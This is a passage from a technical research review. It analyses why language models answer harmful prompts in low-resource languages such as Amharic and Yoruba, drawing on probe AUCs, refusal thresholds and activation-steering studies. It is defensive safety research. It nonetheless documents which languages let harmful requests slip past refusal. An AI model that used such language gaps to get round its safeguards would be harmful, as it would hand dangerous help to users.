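The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper states that low-resource safety failures are "not representation failures". Their conclusion is more cautious. They rule out only a "complete absence" of harmfulness information as the explanation for many failures, and they accept that scores can weaken as well as shift.

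Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2, and that the model refuses any prompt scoring above 6. In a high-resource language, harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 2. In a low-resource language, they average 5 and 1. With equal spreads, AUC depends only on the distance between the averages:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

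Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The table also includes a language in which both averages fall by 5, so the distance between them stays the same.

| Case | Harmful average | Harmless average | Threshold | AUC | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
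| Low-resource | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.92 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Low-resource, lower threshold | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Shift only | 5 | -3 | 6 | 0.998 | 30.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Shift only, lower threshold | 5 | -3 | 1 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

At the original threshold, the low-resource and shift-only languages have the same refusal rate for harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold fully restores the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts in the shift-only language. In the low-resource language, lowering it to 3 raises refusal of harmful prompts from 30.9% to 84.1%, but also raises refusal of harmless prompts from 0.6% to 15.9%. No other threshold separates harmful from harmless prompts better, because 3 is midway between their averages.

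Selectivity is 65 points lower in the low-resource language than in the high-resource one. Using the best threshold for the low-resource language recovers 38 of those points, because its scores have shifted. The other 27 are lost because the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 4 units apart instead of 8. Both explanations, shifted scores and reduced separation, therefore account for part of the drop.

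A high AUC can also accompany a substantial loss of selectivity. Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.85 limits selectivity to about 54 points even at the best possible threshold, while the three models average 87 points in high-resource languages. With AUCs just above 0.85, moving the threshold might therefore close only part of the refusal gap.

### Checking the threshold against refusal rates

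Refusal rates offer another way to test the threshold account. If a model refuses whenever a score exceeds a fixed threshold, its harmful and harmless refusal rates together determine how well that score separates the prompts. Let $H$ and $N$ be the two rates, as fractions. With the same normal distributions,

$$\text{implied AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(N)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

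where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$. The threshold cancels out, so a low refusal rate does not by itself lower the result. Using the low-resource rates from the invented example, 30.9% and 0.6%, the formula gives 0.92 again. The table applies it to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in the unmodified models.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
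| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Khmer | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Sinhala | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Burmese | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Yoruba | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

If the harmfulness score alone determined refusal, these values would be close to the AUCs measured from the activations. For Gemma, they are plausible in every language except perhaps Yoruba. Llama in Swahili fits particularly well because it refuses fewer than half of the harmful prompts but almost no harmless ones, as would happen if the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well but mostly fell below the refusal threshold.

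A refusal threshold that is too high explains Qwen's results poorly. Qwen's implied AUCs are below 0.8 in all six low-resource languages and close to 0.5 in Amharic and Yoruba. Llama's is also close to 0.5 in Amharic. Too high a threshold would make refusals rare, but most of the refused prompts should still be harmful. Qwen instead refuses harmless Amharic prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. If the activations separate these prompts as well as Aziz and colleagues report, Qwen's refusals in Amharic can't depend mainly on the harmfulness score.

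Refusals of harmless prompts are a problem for the threshold account more generally. Lower scores should make models refuse fewer harmless prompts, as in the invented example, but the real models refuse more of them in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, even when Yoruba is excluded. Some refusals must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the model replies that it doesn't understand the language, which would lower the implied AUC without any change in how the model represents harm. Refusals without a harm signal occur in English too. Most of the harmless prompts refused in Zhao and colleagues' study were represented like other harmless prompts at the end of the request.

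These calculations assume that harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with the same spread, so small differences in the table mean little. But unequal spreads are unlikely to explain near-chance values if the activations separate the prompts well.

### From a shared harm signal to language-specific refusal

The harm signal might also be strong enough but fail to trigger refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, argue that this happens in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the main languages of India. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one.

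At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English one. A classifier could identify a prompt's language from its activation 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11, so the model represented harm in much the same way across languages where the differences between them were smallest. However, the signal was stronger in English, where the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. This matches the short-distance case.

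The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and was by far the largest in the final layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that detecting harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, and that the gap between languages arises after detection. In Aziz and colleagues' account, by contrast, refusal depends on how far a prompt moves along a single direction. The measurements aren't directly comparable, because Kompella and Mahajan took the harmfulness direction from the prompt and the refusal direction from the point where the model commits to refusing or complying.

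The separation between the steps can't explain the gap by itself, since the two directions are just as close to perpendicular in English, where the model refuses more reliably. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model may also depend on different components to produce a refusal in each language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At the last layer, at most two were. Training on English refusals may therefore not change the components used for refusals in Tamil. This evidence is correlational, but the same loss of overlap appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

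The result is useful because the gap exists even though the models seem to detect harm in all of these languages. It provides little evidence about Yoruba or Amharic, because Sarvam AI trained the model specifically for Indian languages and Hindi is a medium-resource language by Aziz and colleagues' cut-offs.

*Minionese* covers languages with much less text and supports a mixed account. It treats a model as refusing when a prompt's projection along the English refusal direction reaches a threshold, and uses the term "subthreshold activation" for harmful prompts that carry a usable signal but don't reach it. For each language and layer, the paper classifies the failure as a weak harm signal, a suppressed refusal signal or both. Most cases involved both. A few in the lowest tier involved only a weak harm signal, and none involved only a suppressed refusal signal.

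If harm drives refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. *Minionese* found this in Qwen, where the correlation across languages was 0.53, but the correlation was -0.79 in Aya and -0.68 in Llama. In those two models, a strong harm signal at the end of the request did not generally lead to a strong refusal signal at the end of the template. This is consistent with a failure between detection and refusal, but not with a fixed threshold that converts harm signals into refusal signals in the same way in every language.

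## Is harmfulness really readable from low-resource activations?

The evidence for weak separation is mostly low silhouette scores, while the evidence that models represent harm without refusing is mostly high AUCs. Both sets of measurements can be right, because the same activations can produce both results. But a high AUC may show that the model represents harm, or only that the harmful prompts in a dataset differ from the harmless ones in something simpler, such as topic or phrasing.

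### Silhouette score and AUC on the same prompts

Variation unrelated to harm lowers the silhouette score but not the AUC, and a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that activations vary independently in $n$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the harmful and harmless averages lie $g$ units apart along the harmfulness direction. Two prompts from the same group are then about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, and two from different groups about $\sqrt{2n + g^2}$ apart. This gives

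$$\text{silhouette} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2n}{2n + g^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Only the silhouette score depends on $n$. The table shows the results for a gap of 4.

| Dimensions with variation | Silhouette score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
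| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.998 |

A single silhouette score reveals little on its own, because the AUC it corresponds to under the same formulas depends on the number of dimensions of unrelated variation. Ivanova measured a score of 0.065 for Tajik, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88 with 10 such dimensions and above 0.99 with 50. Comparing scores between languages is more informative if the unrelated variation is about the same in each.

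*Minionese* reports silhouette scores and probe AUCs for the same prompts. Swahili's silhouette scores are unusually low, but probe AUCs are at least 0.85 for the three upper resource tiers, which include Swahili. Variation unrelated to harmfulness explains less of this disagreement than it otherwise would, because the paper projects the activations onto the harmfulness subspace before computing silhouette scores. However, an AUC of 0.85 still allows considerable overlap between harmful and harmless prompts, since under the assumptions above their averages are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart.

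AUC along one direction is the better guide to refusal if refusal depends mainly on that direction. *Minionese* offers some support for this. The main direction separating harmful from harmless English prompts carried over to other languages, but the additional directions the researchers found had near-zero or negative margins there. However, AUC still depends on the quality of the prompts used to compute it.

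### Topic and style in the test prompts

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and its harmless ones from Alpaca. The harmful prompts are largely blunt requests for something dangerous or illegal, while the harmless ones cover everyday tasks, so a classifier could tell them apart without detecting harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that this happens in English. They trained probes on last-layer activations to distinguish several harmful datasets from Alpaca. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by replacing a dangerous object with bread. On AdvBench, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on the original prompts but only 20.6% on the rewrites, so it labelled about four in five harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased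 the rewrites, changing their form but not their content, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the probe had evidently learned how harmful prompts are phrased.

A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also exceeded 95% accuracy on most of these datasets, so a classifier can separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly without any understanding of harm.

Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from other sources. MultiJail contains translations by native speakers into languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, and IndoSafety contains prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages. Gemma's best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, while Llama's best reached 71% on IndoSafety. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless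 ones. These results show that the classifiers did not depend on quirks of AdvBench. But the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as before, so a classifier could do well by recognizing everyday instructions and treating everything else as harmful.

Removing the harmfulness direction stops refusal in high-resource languages, so the direction probably captures more than style. But it can combine harm and style, in which case this steering result and the AUC may come from different parts of it.

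Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first controls refusal and the second reflects style. In English, harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (8, 6), so the direction between them is (0.8, 0.6), and harmful prompts score an average of 10 along it. In a low-resource language, translation preserves the style but the model fails to represent the harm, so harmful prompts average (0, 6). They still score an average of 3.6. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is 0.90.

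Removing the direction from the English activations turns (8, 6) into (0, 0) and ends refusal. Adding enough of it in the low-resource language raises the first number and restores refusal. The example therefore reproduces the main results of Aziz and colleagues: a high AUC, lower scores in low-resource languages, and steering that can both remove and restore refusal. It does so even though the low-resource prompts contribute nothing to refusal on their own. Real activations are unlikely to be this extreme, but ruling this case out requires testing harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones. In the example, those harmless prompts would also average (0, 6), and AUC would fall to 0.5.

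In English, a direction based on AdvBench and Alpaca captures more than style. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, computed such directions for five models and tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair matched a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorized investigation. The directions' AUC fell from at least 0.996 on a broad test set to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs. Classifiers using only the text fell further, from about 0.98 to between 0.54 and 0.57. Topic and wording therefore explain much of the near-perfect separation on the broad test set, but not all of it.

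The distinction was also easier to read when Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs. In three of the models, these classifiers reached AUCs of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. A low AUC along one direction can therefore mean that the direction is poor, even though the activations contain the information.

### Matched pairs in 18 languages

The 385 matched pairs in *Minionese* remove many of these cues. To build them, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra took harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write the harmless versions. Human reviewers checked the results, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The benchmark also includes rewritten prompts, but the findings below concern plain translations.

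The researchers evaluated each probe with five-fold cross-validation. In all three models, AUC was high from the early layers onwards for the three upper language tiers. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen and Aya answer nearly all harmful prompts even though a probe can tell them from harmless ones. AUC declined mainly in the lowest tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers of all three models.

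The strong results are better evidence than a similar AUC on PolyRefuse, but the pairs still differ in vocabulary. In one pair, a letter that incites violence becomes a letter that encourages peace. A probe could succeed by recognizing violent words, so the results for Hindi or Turkish show that the activations reflect dangerous vocabulary, but perhaps not what the user wants.

The near-chance results for Yoruba seem to contradict Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs far above chance in every low-resource language they tested, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

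| | Aziz and colleagues | *Minionese* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | Everyday instructions | The harmful prompt with its harmful phrase replaced |
| Classifier | One direction from ten high-resource languages | A new probe for each language |
| Layers | Layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma | All layers, with the fall in late ones |
| Position | Final token | Last token after the instruction |
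| Models | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Llama, Qwen, Aya |
| Yoruba | Far above chance | Near chance in late layers |

A difference in models can't explain the conflict, because both experiments include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Token position probably can't explain it either, because both experiments seem to use the last token before the reply begins.

The results might differ because they come from different layers. Aziz and colleagues measured activations about a third of the way through Llama and about halfway through Qwen, while the probes in *Minionese* approached chance in later layers. Information about harm in Yoruba could be present in the middle layers and fade before the model produces its reply. That would also fit Qwen's behavior in Yoruba, where it refuses harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates.

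The prompts are at least as likely an explanation. If a translation garbles part of a PolyRefuse prompt, the rest still differs from an everyday instruction. In *Minionese*, the two prompts in a pair differ by only one phrase, so garbling that phrase makes them nearly identical. Because Google Translate is unreliable with Yoruba tone marks, some Yoruba pairs may contain no clear difference for the model to represent.

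The classifiers also differ in how noisy they are. Each *Minionese* probe had to fit thousands of weights to about 616 prompts, so it could easily miss a weak signal. The direction used by Aziz and colleagues is much less noisy because it averages over thousands of prompts in languages that the models handle well. Chance-level accuracy from the probes therefore doesn't prove that the signal is missing. Running both classifiers on the same Yoruba prompts at the same layers would show which of these differences matters.

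### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A more direct test of the PolyRefuse results uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest has English prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with harmful prompts that look similar. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages without further training. The easy test was to separate harmful prompts in AdvBench from harmless ones in Alpaca, and the hard test was to separate the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest. The table gives the AUCs for English and six of the nine other languages.

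| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

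The easy test repeats the pattern Aziz and colleagues found, with high AUCs even in Amharic. On the hard test, AUC barely changes in high-resource languages but drops substantially in low-resource ones. For Amharic in Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for AUC is 0.496 to 0.601, which includes the chance level of 0.5, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing.

Prompt length explains some of the difference in difficulty. A classifier using only length scored 0.69 on the easy English prompts and 0.53 on the hard ones.

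Balani and Panda also checked whether poor translation could explain the drop. They translated each language's prompts back into English and measured how closely the result matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly identical match scores, yet in Qwen the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

This check can miss the most important errors, where a translation uses the wrong meaning of an English word. Many harmless XSTest prompts depend on a word with two meanings. If an Amharic translation of a question about killing a computer process uses the verb for killing a person, the question becomes violent or meaningless. Translating it back into English still produces "kill", so the match looks good. Speakers of each language would have to check the prompts to rule this out.

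Fragmented tokenization may also contribute to the drop in AUC. Across the nine languages, AUC tended to fall more where words broke into more tokens, and controlling for this removed roughly half of the link between resource tier and the drop. Hindi is an exception. In Qwen, it needs about as many tokens per English word as Amharic, but its AUC fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.42 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of training data.

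The experiment also changed the harmful prompts, which came from AdvBench in the easy test and from XSTest in the hard one. Milder or more ambiguous harmful prompts could therefore account for part of the drop. Schwarz's broad test set paired AdvBench with harmless XSTest prompts, and the English AUCs were still at least 0.996. But *False Sense of Security* reports that probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts, so the difficulty of these prompts depends on the probe.

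Balani and Panda also changed the layer between tests, choosing whichever was best for English. In Qwen, this was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 of 28 for the hard ones. If low-resource activations differ more from English ones in late layers, as the *Minionese* results for Yoruba and Zulu might suggest, moving to the later layer would lower AUC even with the same prompts.

The paper also describes the 200 harmful prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a wording error, because the group sizes match XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. If the description were accurate, both groups would be harmless and the test would measure nothing about harm.

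Despite these problems, the results make it hard to claim that the harm signal survives intact in low-resource languages. Amharic resembles the invented example in which only style carried over. In Swahili and Telugu, AUCs near 0.8 suggest that part of the distinction remains. The probes were trained on English, so the low AUCs could also mean that these languages represent harm along a different direction. Training probes on the hard prompts in Amharic would test this.

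A damaged harmfulness signal still doesn't fully explain the refusal gap. Aziz and colleagues measured the gap on openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse by roughly detecting that the topic is dangerous. A model that couldn't distinguish killing a process from killing a person should refuse too many Amharic prompts, but Qwen refuses almost none.

### What counts as a mixed failure

*Minionese* classifies most failures as mixed rather than purely upstream (a weak harm signal) or purely downstream (a weak refusal signal). The paper defines "mixed" in two ways, so this result may not be a compromise between the two views.

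The paper defines mixed failures inconsistently, so their dominance can't decide between the views. When it introduces the categories, it defines a mixed failure as one in which both signals are weak, which would at least partly support weak separation. When it presents the results, it describes the harm signal as present and the refusal signal as below the threshold, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues argue. The paper also attributes failures in the lowest tier to a collapsed representation of harm, although it classifies only a few of them as upstream.

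The threshold is also a problem because it is 0.95 for every model and layer, while the scale of the activations varies. Along the main refusal direction, harmful and harmless English prompts are more than three times as far apart in Qwen as in Llama. If the threshold uses the same units, it lies much closer to the harmless prompts in Qwen than in Llama. A threshold fitted to each model's actual refusals would be easier to interpret.

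*Minionese* is a workshop paper and makes no causal claim. The correlation between its harm and refusal signals changes sign between models, so the relationship between them is uncertain. Its matched prompts are a more lasting contribution than its classification of failures, because other researchers can reuse them with better thresholds and probes.

### Readable information and used information

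A reliable probe shows only that the activation contains information about harmfulness. If the activation preserves the prompt's words, a classifier can learn which words are harmful even if the model has not. Schwarz found that classifiers could do much the same without the five models' activations. After training on matched pairs, they reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 using either the text alone or a small separate model's representation of it.

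*Minionese* has this weakness because it trains a new probe for each language. A probe trained only on English cannot learn which Swahili words are harmful, so if it separates harmful from harmless Swahili prompts, the model must have connected those words to a representation it also uses for English. Such transfer is therefore stronger evidence that the model has processed the meaning. The direction derived from ten high-resource languages has a further advantage, because removing it affects refusal.

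Even when a probe trained on English works in another language, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that probes trained on English gave harmful Swahili prompts in Mistral a raised probability of being unsafe. But the difference between activations for harmful and safe Swahili prompts pointed slightly away from the English refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of -0.15. The probes may have responded to features that accompany unsafe requests without triggering refusal. High probabilities for harmful prompts also don't show that the probes can tell harmful prompts from safe ones unless safe Swahili prompts get lower probabilities.

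The largest gap between how often a classifier detects harmful prompts and how often the model refuses them may be in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's activations for high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples. It labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic test prompts as harmful, while the unmodified model refused 4.4% of them. This gap doesn't establish that Qwen represents harm in Amharic and fails to act on it, because the classifier may be detecting mostly topic and style. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe was close to chance in the same model and language when the harmless prompts contained alarming words.

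Swapping activations within matched pairs would test more directly whether the model uses the information. Researchers would run both prompts of a pair, replace the harmful prompt's activation at one layer with the harmless prompt's, and check whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. They would then make the opposite swap. If a probe can distinguish the prompts in both English and Swahili, but the swaps change refusal only in English, the information in Swahili is readable but unused. In a language where the model almost never refuses, only the second swap is informative, and even then researchers would have to measure small changes in the probability of refusal instead of counting refusals.

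## Does supplying the missing signal restore refusal?

If a model can refuse in every language but gets too weak a signal from prompts in Khmer or Tajik, adding the shared refusal direction to its activations should make it refuse those prompts. Several groups have tried this, and models usually refuse more harmful prompts as a result. However, that increase alone is weak evidence about why the models failed to refuse before.

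### Why more refusals prove little

Adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues showed in English. Aziz and colleagues report an extreme case with AdaSteer, an existing steering method they used for comparison. It raised Qwen's refusal rate from 4.4% to 71.9% on harmful Amharic prompts, but also from 5.4% to 81.6% on harmless ones, so Qwen became worse at telling the two apart.

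The useful measure is therefore selectivity. Suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the model refuses any prompt scoring above 6. In one language, the scores are low but distinct, averaging 5 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. In another, they overlap, averaging 1.5 and 1. The table shows what happens when researchers add the same amount to every prompt's score.

| Scores | Amount added | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Selectivity |
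|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low but distinct | 0 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 30 |
| Low but distinct | 3 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68 |
| Low but distinct | 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Overlapping | 0 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Overlapping | 3 | 22.7% | 15.9% | 7 |
| Overlapping | 10 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 0 |

Adding enough of the missing signal produces near-total refusal in both languages. Identifying which language already had a usable signal therefore requires a moderate addition, with harmless prompts as a control.

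### Adding the English direction

Wang and colleagues added the English refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, which cut compliance with harmful Yoruba prompts from 58% to 28%. Ivanova repeated the test in Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance fell from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

In Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, adding the missing signal made the model refuse a little over half of the prompts it had previously answered. In Belarusian, it refused about 96% of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal is hard to induce in a language where the model has no safety alignment. Ivanova likewise attributes the partial effect to representations that align weakly with English.

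The added signal may also be too small for some languages. In Aziz and colleagues' test of the smaller Qwen model, low-resource languages needed a larger addition. An amount that is enough for Belarusian may leave many Tajik prompts below the threshold for refusal, even if the refusal mechanism responds normally.

These experiments show that the models can refuse in all four languages, so the original failures weren't due to a complete inability to refuse. But both studies measured compliance only on harmful prompts. The drop in compliance in Tajik would look the same if the model had also started refusing harmless requests, such as recipes and homework questions.

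### An equal push for harmful and harmless prompts

Kompella and Mahajan tested this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for Indian languages. At layer 10 of 19, they added the same amount of the harmfulness direction to harmful prompts that the model had answered and to similar harmless ones. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made the model refuse only about 13% of the harmful prompts, so disturbing the activations does not explain most of the effect.

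Adding the same signal to every prompt gives Sarvam-30B no information about which prompts are harmful, so the model must already have represented the difference. This is strong evidence against overlap between its representations of harmful and harmless prompts in these languages. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates are far apart, at 50% to 78% for harmful prompts and 1% to 13% for harmless ones.

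Kompella and Mahajan also tried an intervention that added no harm signal. In the model's last layer, attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, pushed against refusal. When they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless prompts. Its predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse. The model must already have had a harm signal that was too weak to trigger refusal. This doesn't explain why the gap depends on language, though, unless attention pushes harder against refusal in Hindi or Tamil than in English.

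Adding the direction worked best between layers 5 and 10 and much less well from layer 12 onwards, so whether the model refuses seems to be mostly determined by then. Adding it in a single pass raised the probability of refusal words at layer 10, but the effect faded within about two layers. Kompella and Mahajan had to repeat the addition at every step of the reply to produce refusals. A harm signal in the prompt's activation may therefore not be enough to trigger refusal if it doesn't persist while the model writes.

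It is unclear how much of this applies to Yoruba or Amharic. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and 90% to 95% of the characters in that reasoning are English letters and symbols, even when the prompt is in an Indian language. The model may in effect restate the request in English before judging it. Qwen2.5-7B has no such reasoning stage, and its Amharic is probably much weaker than Sarvam-30B's Hindi.

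### A minimum score in four Nigerian languages

For languages with less text, the closest experiment comes from Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, which covers Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a language of north-central Nigeria with about two million speakers. Faruna computed a refusal direction $v$ from English prompts and used it to set a minimum score $\alpha$:

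$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - h^\top v)\, v$$

If a prompt's activation $h$ scores below $\alpha$, the formula raises the score to $\alpha$. Otherwise, it leaves $h$ unchanged. The formula applies to both harmful and harmless prompts.

One consequence, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a harmful and a harmless prompt that both start below $\alpha$ end up with the same score, so the direction no longer distinguishes them at that layer. If the model still refuses mainly the harmful one, it must be using other information in the activation.

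The table shows Faruna's results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest minimum tested. The refusal rates for harmful prompts after steering are the original rates plus the reported gains.

| Language | Harmful refusal before | Harmful refusal after | Harmless refusal after | Selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 |
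| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 1 |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1 |

Refusal of harmful prompts rises by about the same amount in Hausa and Igala, but the rise is mostly limited to harmful prompts only in Igala. The Igbo and Igala results suggest that Qwen represents some difference between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages and can use it once the refusal signal is strong enough. In Hausa, strengthening the signal makes Qwen refuse prompts almost regardless of content, as expected from overlap or poor comprehension. The Igala result is clearer still in Mistral-7B, where refusal rises by 75 points on harmful prompts and is only 6% on harmless ones.

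In a manual check of 128 replies, however, most of the counted refusals from the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters expressed uncertainty about the language and did not object to the request. Faruna therefore treats the gains in these models as upper bounds. The uncertain replies are consistent with poor comprehension, but uncertainty about Igala should affect harmless prompts as well, and Qwen refused few of those. In Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, the annotator judged 92% of the counted refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine. Most of these identified the harm, which suggests the model understood at least that part of the request. But there was only one annotator, and Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless prompts, so its near-perfect refusal of harmful prompts after steering is hard to interpret.

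The Llama-3-8B results show why that control is needed. Steering reportedly raised refusal of harmful prompts by about 80 points in all four Nigerian languages, but the model then refused 98% to 100% of harmless prompts too. Some of the reported gains are also impossible. In Igbo, for instance, adding 80 points to the original rate of 30% would give 110%.

Faruna also tried a single feature from a sparse autoencoder in place of the full direction. Faruna argues that this avoids needless refusals because it changes the model's next-word probabilities very little, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of that change) below 1. But the best Igbo result had a divergence of 2.35. In the Qwen experiment, the divergence for Hausa was 0.49, yet the model refused half of the harmless prompts. Without a direct count of refusals of harmless prompts, the single-feature results are weak evidence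 about the cause of the gap.

Faruna concludes from the Arabic results that the model represents safety in a different region of activation space in Arabic than in English. This conclusion conflicts with the PolyRefuse studies. Faruna found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, while Aziz and colleagues found 82.5% for the same model. A gap that large suggests a difference in the prompts or in how the studies counted refusals, so the Arabic result is weak evidence that the model represents safety differently in the two languages.

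### Adding or removing the direction case by case

Aziz and colleagues pushed a prompt towards refusal only if a classifier predicted that it was harmful. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages and projected each activation onto the space these directions span. This reduces a prompt to ten numbers, which are the classifier's input. They trained the classifier on high-resource prompts and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, mainly to set the threshold.

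If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the pooled high-resource direction. If it labels the prompt harmless, the method removes the activation's component along that direction. The amount added is

$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(\text{harmful scores}) - Q_{0.25}(\text{harmless scores})$$

where $Q_{0.75}$ and $Q_{0.25}$ are the 75th and 25th percentiles in high-resource languages. This is a generous amount. It would move a prompt from a fairly low score for a harmless high-resource prompt to a fairly high score for a harmful one.

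Across the six low-resource languages and three models, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful prompts, but only from 9.9% to 12.7% on harmless ones. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, rose from 34 to 54.5 points, still far below the 87 points in high-resource languages. The table gives selectivity for each model.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource data only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
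|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Gemma and Qwen made most of their gains without any target-language examples. The distinction that the classifier learned from languages such as English, French and Chinese must therefore also hold in these models' activations for low-resource languages. In Llama, the same procedure reduced refusal of harmful Khmer prompts from 44.8% to 25.3%, probably because the classifier labelled many of them harmless and the method then removed the direction that would have led to refusal.

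With the 64 target-language examples, refusal of those Khmer prompts rose to 58.2%. So few examples could not teach Llama to understand Khmer, but they are enough to correct a threshold that is too high for Khmer scores. This is good evidence that Llama's scores for Khmer prompts are shifted downwards, but that harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones.

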